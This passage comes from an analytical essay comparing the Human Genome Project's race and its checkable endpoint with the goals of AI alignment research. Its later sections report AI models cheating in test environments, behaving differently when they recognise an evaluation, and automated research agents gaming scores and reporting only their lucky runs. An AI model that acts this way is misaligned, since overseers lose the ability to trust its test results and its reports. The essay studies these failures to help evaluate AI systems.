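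Celera's sequence was not fully independent of the public project. Myers and colleagues granted that neither of the two assemblies in Celera's paper was a pure application of whole-genome shotgun. The first, built without using the public clones' positions, had nearly 119,000 scaffolds. That is close to Olson's forecast, although the larger scaffolds held about 80% of the gene-containing part of the genome. For the second, Celera sorted its reads by matching them to the public project's mapped clones, then assembled each region separately, a method close to the public project's. All the biological findings in the paper were based on this second assembly.

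Later work supported whole-genome shotgun more than it supported the 2001 paper. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) describes an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own reads. Its order and orientation agreed with 97% of the nearly finished public sequence. It was better than the public draft on order but covered near-identical repeats less well. *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* (2007) reports one person's genome, assembled entirely from shotgun reads at 7.5x coverage. According to Omics Omics, every genome project now uses some form of whole-genome shotgun.

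Celera was right about the method, but its speed in 2000 is weak evidence of what a company could have done alone, because it could use the sequence and maps that the public project put online for anyone.

### Would the project have finished as early without Celera?

Patrinos, DeLisi and Galas wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the project was unlikely to have finished when it did without Celera's "massive effort". They also said that the data would have taken many more years to produce without capillary machines, and they did not try to separate the effects of the two.

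There is good evidence that Celera put pressure on the public project. Soon after Celera's announcement, Phil Green, who wrote the project's assembly software, saw "significant political advantages" in publishing something a year before Venter, according to an email quoted in Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024). Sulston recalls that not all of the five big centres cared about beating Celera. As long as some did, the others had to keep up or lose parts of the genome to faster colleagues.

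Yet much of the acceleration was already under way. Sulston (2002), in *Megalomania*, describes asking the Wellcome Trust in December 1994 for help sequencing most of the genome by 2001, more than three years before Celera chose the same date. According to a report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Collins thought the project was behind schedule and tried to speed it up between 1993 and 1998. NHGRI's staff had always planned to decide on a scale-up for 1999, when the pilot grants ended. In Britain, as described in yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, the Wellcome Trust was already considering the Sanger Centre's request for more money when Celera appeared. The trust then raised the centre's target from a sixth of the genome to a third.

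The new machines would also have arrived without Celera. The public centres had known about capillary sequencing for some time, and their demand had helped bring it about. Celera's launch probably made them buy more machines sooner, at $300,000 each. Tony White, Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, later boasted of having "set off an arms race" in which even the government had to buy from his company. But Applied Biosystems could scarcely meet the demand, and Celera and the public centres each complained that it favoured the other. For a while, Celera may have made it harder for the public centres to get the machines they wanted.

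Collins accepted in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* that competition was an extra incentive, but called it "misguided" to suggest that the increases in output would not have happened without it. He led the public effort, so he had an obvious reason to say this. Those on the other side were not neutral either, since by their own account the Energy Department office they had all run provided the initial money behind Celera's effort.

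It is also unclear whether Celera helped the public project's funding. The sequencing centres' budgets rose sharply in 1999, but some of that increase was planned. Venter kept hinting that the government was wasting its money, and Collins told the foreign centres that Congress was under pressure to shut the public effort down. If Congress had done so, the rivalry would have delayed a free and complete sequence, perhaps by years.

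Celera's effect on the draft is much clearer than its effect on the finished sequence. Before May 1998 the agencies had no official plan for a draft, although Sulston and Waterston had argued for one in the mid-1990s. The agencies adopted the goal within five months of Celera's announcement and then brought the deadline forward by at least 18 months. The Houston decision also depended on new money and machines, but the centres seem unlikely to have accepted such a risky timetable without a rival. Celera probably brought the draft forward by at least a year.

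Competition from Celera may have sped up the finished sequence only slightly. At the time of the Houston meeting, the centres had finished about 15% of the genome, and Waterston thought they could finish about half by the end of 2000 if they stuck to their existing approach. At that average pace, 35 percentage points in 22 months, the other half would have taken another 31 months, until the summer of 2003, a few months after the project actually ended.

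This is a rough calculation. The pace would probably have kept rising, though the hardest stretches of the genome would have come last. Waterston's forecast also assumed the larger budgets of 1999, for which Celera may deserve some credit. But the calculation suggests that competition saved less than the two years by which the official deadline moved, from 2005 to 2003. In the short run, the draft took effort away from finishing the sequence.

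Competition therefore explains less of the early finish than cheaper sequencing does. It mainly changed the order of the work, so biologists had a usable draft sooner.

### What the race cost

The push for the draft concentrated the work in five centres and damaged relations with the rest. Five American laboratories from the pilots learned in March 1999 that they would get none of the new grants. The foreign partners were equally surprised. André Rosenthal, who led a German centre, had risked his career to persuade his government to accept free data release and expected to sequence about 7% of the genome. He told *Science* that the announcement made his group seem "not needed". In May Collins apologised to the partners, who kept their claims to parts of chromosomes on condition that they met the new deadline.

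Celera's data was also less open than its first announcement had suggested. In May 1998 Perkin-Elmer said that the new company planned to make its sequence publicly available, but the NIH staff who met its representatives that spring recall a plan to sell the data and bypass the public databases. By February 2001, California Healthline reported, critics were complaining that Celera restricted access to its data and charged for it. Celera could use the public sequence released each day, while the consortium had no such access to Celera's.

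The most serious criticism of the public project's haste concerns the people whose DNA it sequenced. Undark, an online science magazine, reviewed more than 100 documents from NHGRI's archive. Twenty volunteers gave blood at a cancer institute in Buffalo, New York, in spring 1997. They signed a form stating that the researchers expected no more than 10% of the final sequence to come from any one of them. In the draft published in 2001, just over 74% came from a single man, known as RP11.

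The leaders had intended to use about ten new collections of cloned DNA, each from a different donor. By September 1998 they were moving towards taking most of the sequence from a single collection. That month Collins wrote to colleagues that the wording on the form made him uneasy, but that "expect" did not strictly forbid using more. He asked, "how far can we push this?" In October he joined a call with the head of the institute's ethics board. According to another participant's notes, he warned that a 10% limit would devastate the project's momentum.

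RP11 could have been any of the ten male volunteers, so asking his permission would have meant contacting them all. The board voted unanimously against trying. It reasoned that the 10% figure was not a guarantee, that a search might expose the donor, and that delaying a project with medical benefits would itself be unethical.

Patrinos told Undark that "we were panicking" and that the project was under great pressure to finish on time. Waterston said that in the "crush with Celera" no second collection was ready to use. Pieter de Jong, who made the Buffalo collections, thought the main reason was that the leaders didn't want to lose the race. But Collins said that Celera was "not the driving factor at all", and that mixing DNA from many people would have made errors more likely because people differ in their large insertions and deletions.

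The dates support Patrinos and Waterston. De Jong's records indicate that he had not completed his second collection when the project announced its new deadlines in September 1998. With more time, the centres could have used several donors, though perhaps not ten. Waterston also thought that mixing donors was a minor problem, confined to certain regions. But these are recollections from more than 25 years later, and the race did not cause all of the project's consent problems. In 1996, two years before Celera was founded, the project's leaders discovered that researchers had made several earlier collections without proper consent.

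Legal and ethical experts told Undark that RP11 probably suffered no concrete harm. Paul Appelbaum, a medical ethicist at Columbia University, argued that breaking a promise in a signed consent form is still serious because it undermines trust in research. RP11's DNA still makes up more than 70% of the most widely used versions of the reference genome, and the project's leaders have never tried to tell him.

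## Which alignment goals have an endpoint that can be checked

Celera and the public project disagreed about methods and dates, but both were sequencing the same three billion letters, and anyone could compare the results. Alignment programmes have also announced deadlines, but what they would have to deliver is less clear. The genome project's endpoint passed four tests: people knew how much work there was, outsiders could measure errors, partial progress counted, and completion did not depend on later events. Most of the best-known alignment programmes fail at least one of these tests.

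### Four programmes with deadlines

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious goal. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set out to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027, where superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. It committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to build an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. According to a footnote, success would require OpenAI to "convince the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved". The company disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both its leaders left.

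The footnote deserves some credit for making success depend on people outside OpenAI, but agreement among researchers is not a measurement. Researchers who doubted OpenAI's solution could only have argued about it, without a test they could repeat as a laboratory could resequence a doubtful stretch of DNA. The community might also have been convinced in 2027 and changed its mind after a failure in 2029.

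OpenAI's later targets concern automated researchers. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the goal for March 2028 was to have "a true automated AI researcher and define what that means". The goal therefore included deciding what would count as an automated researcher. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states the target more loosely, saying the company believes AI systems may by then be doing "a significant fraction" of its research.

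An earlier target, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, has a clearer definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements, but outsiders do not have the internal records behind them. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how much direction an intern is allowed to need.

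These are also goals for the tool. The genome project set a similar goal, to produce 500 million finished letters of DNA a year at under 25 cents each. It could have met that goal without finishing the human genome. OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement and remains aligned.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he leads, aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run he hoped for a "brain scan" with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and he bet that the field would have a reliable tool of this kind within five to ten years. The 2027 goal must therefore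 be either more modest than the scan or more optimistic than the bet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra wrote that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, which suggests the 2027 goal was some way off.

To know that a scan detects most problems, researchers have to know how many there are. They can get around this by planting some. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. If researchers plant 50 faults and a scan finds 40, it has found 80% of them. But faults that arise by themselves may be harder to find. If another team later discovers 100 more faults in the same model that the scan missed, the scan found only 40 out of 150,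 or 27%.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first one did, so it probably found about half of all the faults, and its 15 suggest a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same faults, either because they use similar tools or because the model hides its intentions well.

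The goals of Safeguarded AI, a British programme, are more concrete. ARIA, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is backing it with £59 million to develop AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees of safety. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, David Dalrymple (2024) proposed a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. An AI system would have to be better and more robust than existing operations, in a setting where full deployment was estimated to be worth billions of pounds. Outsiders could check most of these requirements. Dalrymple also hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use the most capable AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

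ARIA later abandoned a phase of the programme meant to train specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary models were likely to gain the same abilities soon. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, whose *Safeguarded AI* replaced the founding thesis. She reported that £18 million had gone instead to tools for writing and checking proofs, and that an early international consensus had become less likely. The programme is starting with cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. It now defines success as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on systems that matter and a toolkit that makes them possible.

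Ammann expects to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious. The genome project's leaders also revised their goals in 1993, when their methods had improved faster than expected, but they replaced old numbers with new ones, while the word "credible" in the programme's goal leaves a lot to judgement. The individual proofs are much easier to check than the overall goal, since each one either passes a checker or fails.

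| Goal | Do people know the amount of work? | Can outsiders measure errors? | Does partial progress count? | Is the result settled on the day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished human sequence, 2003 | Yes, apart from the regions left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superalignment, July 2027 | No | No, they can only judge the argument | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, March 2028 | No | Not without internal records | Yes | Yes, given a definition |
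| Interpretability that detects most problems, 2027 | No | Only for planted or known problems | Yes | No |
| Safeguarded AI's proofs, end of 2027 | Roughly, for each system | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the property as written |

### What a benchmark score can establish

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It can pass all four tests as an endpoint, because anyone with the tasks and the model can count the failures, and a score recorded today will be the same in ten years. But the score may reveal little about anything outside the benchmark.

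Suppose a system misbehaves on a fraction p of requests. The chance that n randomly chosen test requests all go well is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The same formula gives the share of a genome that random reads miss. The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when np, the number of tests times the failure rate, is about 3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the system misbehaves on fewer than three requests in 10,000. At just under that rate, it would still misbehave almost 300,000 times in a billion requests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure.

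Even this assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what the system will face. Dalrymple points out that users can phrase requests in ways no tester thought of, and can build models into larger pieces of software, which multiplies the possibilities. Finding a fault shows there is a problem, but in Dalrymple's view finding none provides "very little confidence" that there isn't. That seems too pessimistic for everyday requests, which testers can sample, but it is about right for rare or unfamiliar situations, which worry people most.

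The Stanford audit of the human genome could generalise from 197 clones because the sequencing centres had made the others in much the same way and had not specially prepared the audited ones. AI developers can't be sure that the behaviour they test is similarly representative. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks, which would be like letting the centres practise on the clones to be audited.

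### What a proof can establish

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a tank loses 10% of its water every hour, and an AI controller then adds between zero and two litres. If the tank holds 20 litres or less now, in an hour it will hold at most:

0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 litres

The same argument applies to every later hour, so a tank that starts with no more than 20 litres will never hold more than 20 at these hourly checks, whatever the controller does within its limits. The argument doesn't require anyone to understand the controller or run it.

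Programmers use the same kind of reasoning, at far greater length, to prove things about software. They write the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. A reader has to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved, but doesn't need to know how anyone found the proof. That makes AI very useful here, since an untrustworthy system can still produce a trustworthy proof. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

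In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years. Ammann cites earlier work in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

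The project did well on the genome tests. There were 123 libraries, anyone with the files can run the checker, and each proof would have been useful without the other 122. But the statements proved can be narrow. For example, one result for a library for RISC-V, a type of processor, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover multithreaded programs, larger inputs or other kinds of error, and it does not show that the library does what its users want.

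Even simple properties are easy to state badly. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice this omission because they know exactly what sorting is.

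For an AI system acting in the world, the property depends on a description of the world as well. The proof about the tank holds as long as the tank really loses 10% an hour. If the drain clogs, the mathematics remains correct and the tank overflows. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the models of the world behind each proof, and gives this example of a safety requirement, here slightly simplified:

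P(there is a person v who is harmed if the AI acts, and not harmed if it does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Under this requirement, the chance that the AI harms anyone who would otherwise have been fine must be below one in 10,000. This protects few people if most would be harmed when the AI does nothing. Suppose the AI balances an electricity grid, and "doing nothing" leaves the grid with no controller. The resulting blackout would harm nearly everyone, so hardly anyone would count as "not harmed if it does nothing", and the requirement would permit the AI to do almost anything to everyone else. Comparing the AI with the grid's present operators instead fixes this example, but somebody would still have to decide whether an hour without power counts as harm, and whether a week without it counts as more.

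Ammann writes that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications (formal statements of what a system must do) and the assumptions around them. In her view, the people affected should also help decide how much risk is acceptable, and a proof checker cannot make that decision for them.

Alignment itself is even harder to specify. A memory error is defined precisely by which addresses a program may use, but nobody has a comparable definition of a system that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. People often have not worked out their own intentions in advance. Even a seemingly narrower goal, such as "never deceives the user", requires defining what the system believes and what the user will take its words to mean. Making proofs easier to produce helps only after someone has written these definitions down.

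### Claims about new situations

People usually want alignment to give them confidence that a system will behave well in situations nobody has tested or described. No amount of good behaviour can prove that it will, though a single failure can show that it won't. The evidence has to come from several sources. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people look for faults, along with the weaknesses of each. Monitoring comes closest to covering new situations, because real users supply them, but it may only catch a failure once it is happening.

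Bowkis and colleagues propose making a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A weather forecaster's calibration is easy to check by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. AI developers have far fewer cases to check. Suppose they estimate a 1% risk for each of five successive systems, and nothing goes wrong. That outcome had a 95% chance if the estimate is right, but it still had a 33% chance if the true risk was 20% each time. Five successes are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 20%. A system that successfully hid its goal would also look like a success.

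The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not think anyone has reached this endpoint. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

### When a model recognises the test

AISI also found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that this matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base release decisions partly on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

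The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion might affect its behaviour equally in both. Researchers have begun to compare its behaviour in the two settings, which is needed to establish a difference.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared AI agents' choices in tests with similar choices in real use, during long tasks where the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to impress their examiners. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was about. In a further experiment, telling the agent that it was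 in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests the opposite. peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

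The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the added line revealed both that this was a test and that the test was about behaviour. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a model's idea of the objective matters more than whether it knows it is being tested.

Errors in alignment tests are hard to correct because their size and even their sign depend on the model and on how it interprets the test's purpose. If every test made models look ten points better than they were, testers could subtract ten. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which should help with decisions that come up often. It helps much less with rare and catastrophic decisions, because there should be no record of them in real use to compare with the test results.

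A cloned piece of DNA has the same sequence whether a laboratory reads it for an audit or for any other reason. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, are just as fixed, and a tester can copy them perfectly. But alignment is about what the model does, which depends on its input. If the input contains clues that the model is being tested, the model may behave differently than it would otherwise.

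Much of interpretability's appeal is that it could let researchers read a model's intentions from its internals and depend less on its answers. Amodei compares judging a deceptive model by its behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Researchers would still need to know that they were reading the model's intentions correctly.

### How much of alignment is done?

In early 1999, anyone could calculate that the Human Genome Project had finished about 8% of the sequence. Nobody can calculate how much of alignment is finished, though some people have tried.

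An estimate posted on LessWrong in early 2026 put alignment at about 10% to 20% done. It drew on a scale by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, on which the problem might turn out to be trivial, as hard as the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as a famous open question in mathematics known as P versus NP, or impossible. The post tried to give these labels numbers by comparing person-years of work:

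| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Alignment and AI safety so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |

If alignment has had 10,000 person-years of work, near the middle of its range, it would be between a third and two-thirds done if it were as hard as steam engine safety, and 0.3% done if it were as hard as Apollo. The post's own figure of 10% to 20% done would imply a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, if progress is proportional to effort. If the problem is more like P versus NP, person-years may be the wrong unit, because most of the work so far could turn out to have followed the wrong approach.

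The numerator is also uncertain, because the person-year figures came mainly from asking AI models for rough estimates. One attempt with Claude gave 5,300 to 8,700 person-years of work on AI safety, and another with ChatGPT gave 12,000 to 26,000. The post leaves the difference unexplained and reports wide error bars. It is best read as one person's careful impression.

Amodei gives a more concrete measure, the number of concepts that researchers can identify inside a model. By 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, it had identified at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. But the billion is a guess, and identifying every concept would still not show whether the model was safe, just as a list of genes does not show whether a patient is ill.

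People disagree about the total partly because they have different systems in mind. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones. People who accept his assessment could call the job nearly finished if they count only today's models, or think the hard part has barely begun if they also count superintelligence.

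### Narrow goals as stages

Some goals that fall short of alignment are still worth pursuing. The genome project's genetic map, finished in 1994, contained almost none of the sequence, but biologists could immediately use it to look for disease genes.

Verified software is useful in a similar way. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. It would keep out human attackers whatever happened to the rest of alignment research, and it might also make break-ins harder for a misaligned AI system. Blocking dangerous actions seems better suited to a checkable endpoint than building AI systems that never attempt them, because people can specify what a firewall must block without defining good intentions.

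ARIA appears to be choosing its goals to fit the tool it has, as the genome project's leaders did in 2003. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asked in a 2026 funding call for the most ambitious security-critical systems that "we can verify today".

Biologists on the genome project knew in advance how its maps would help them assemble the sequence, because a marker showed where on a chromosome a clone belonged. Alignment researchers have no comparable rule for combining a proof about a firewall, a benchmark score and a partial explanation of a model's internals into a reliable estimate of whether the next system is safe.

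## What AI tools now contribute to alignment research

AI agents can already carry out some alignment research from start to finish for a few dollars an hour. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, they got better results than human researchers, but in both studies they had a score to improve. Agents have done much worse when they had to match a good human invention or answer an open question.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

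People may eventually have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. To study this now, researchers use a small, weak model in place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels some training data, making mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The strong model may just copy those mistakes, but it often has knowledge the weak model lacks, and a good training method can bring that knowledge out.

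Researchers measure success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's own test score, "strong ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and "trained strong" is the strong model's score after training with only the weak model's help. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 65% has recovered five points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

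In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had four billion weights and the weak one half a billion. The models' task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent came up with its own ideas, trained models to test them, and posted its findings to a forum that the other agents could read. A separate server kept the correct labels and returned a PGR for each set of predictions.

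Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.23 gets 64.6% right, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets 79.4%. The agents worked for about 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and Claude fees, or about $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its next study. The agents therefore achieved a much higher PGR for about the same money.

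Many of the agents' methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, favoured examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, using the strong model's internals to measure similarity. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking such ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have.

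Researchers still helped by giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction, which made the agents improve faster. Without directions, the agents mostly tried the same few approaches, such as training the student on its own answers. But agents given a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work.

The comparison between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage over the two researchers. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could practise on the test, and some of them gamed the score.

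A better test is whether their methods work on other tasks. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method worked on both tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding, according to *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, a summary of the study. Even 0.47 is about twice what most older methods achieved. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there.

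The researchers also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The method requires the strong model to have clear preferences between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to be useful. Wen and colleagues tried only one way of asking for the preferences and suspect it was the wrong one. A single failed attempt is weak evidence against the agents' other methods, but the study did not produce anything Anthropic could use in a production model.

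### Ten known faults

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026, is closer to the everyday work of alignment. In it, an agent brought an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's alignment scores, but most of the experiments used much smaller models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that already had benchmarks, including deception, flattery, leaking personal information, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train it out of an open model with two to seven billion weights. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor (GPU). The agents were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

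The study scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is the same idea as PGR, with the untrained model's score as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is only 0.43. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent could not score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

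According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark per fault from the agents, and for all ten faults the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost every fault in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because in a further experiment, agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that did not carry over to the withheld one.

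As a human baseline, 28 paid researchers contributed ideas on seven of the ten faults. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on the fault in question. They had up to eight hours each. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults.

Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and learned from each result. Picking the highest of so many scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. The human ideas were also a weak baseline on three of the seven faults, where none of them both scored above zero and left the model's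 general abilities intact.

Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic describes the agents' best method as only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Once a problem has a good way to score results, an experienced researcher's opening suggestion seems to help these agents little. But people had already picked the faults, decided which benchmarks measured them, and read samples of the questions and answers by hand to see whether each benchmark worked.

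Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, and the headline figures leave this out. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but its tests were too small to detect moderate damage, so a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. A company might well refuse a fix for flattery that made its model noticeably worse at doing what users ask.

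An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of these became a method the study reported. In most of them, an agent had run the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance.

The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 matters because the agent was slightly less capable than the model it was training, as people may one day be. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Its best one closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. This result needs more caution than those for the small models because the agent was trying to improve Petri results and Petri also supplied the final score, with no withheld benchmark of a different kind. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

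### Research that is harder to score

Many alignment tasks have no score for an agent to improve. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks "fuzzy" and argue that people may fail to notice when an agent gets them wrong. Two tests from 2026 show how well agents do as research becomes more open-ended, although most of the work tested was general AI research rather than alignment research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method or had internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI scored them by how much of the human method's improvement they could match.

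GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs and reported the lucky ones, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

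The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of its results. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild it after several bad experiments. So the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was a single, demanding task. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many human researchers with the same resources would also have failed to invent one as good. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

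In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 each for running Claude, and a separate budget for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

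The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the other scored 1. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, which surprised most of the study's team. Their first hypotheses were much like those the human authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the ambitious ones too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

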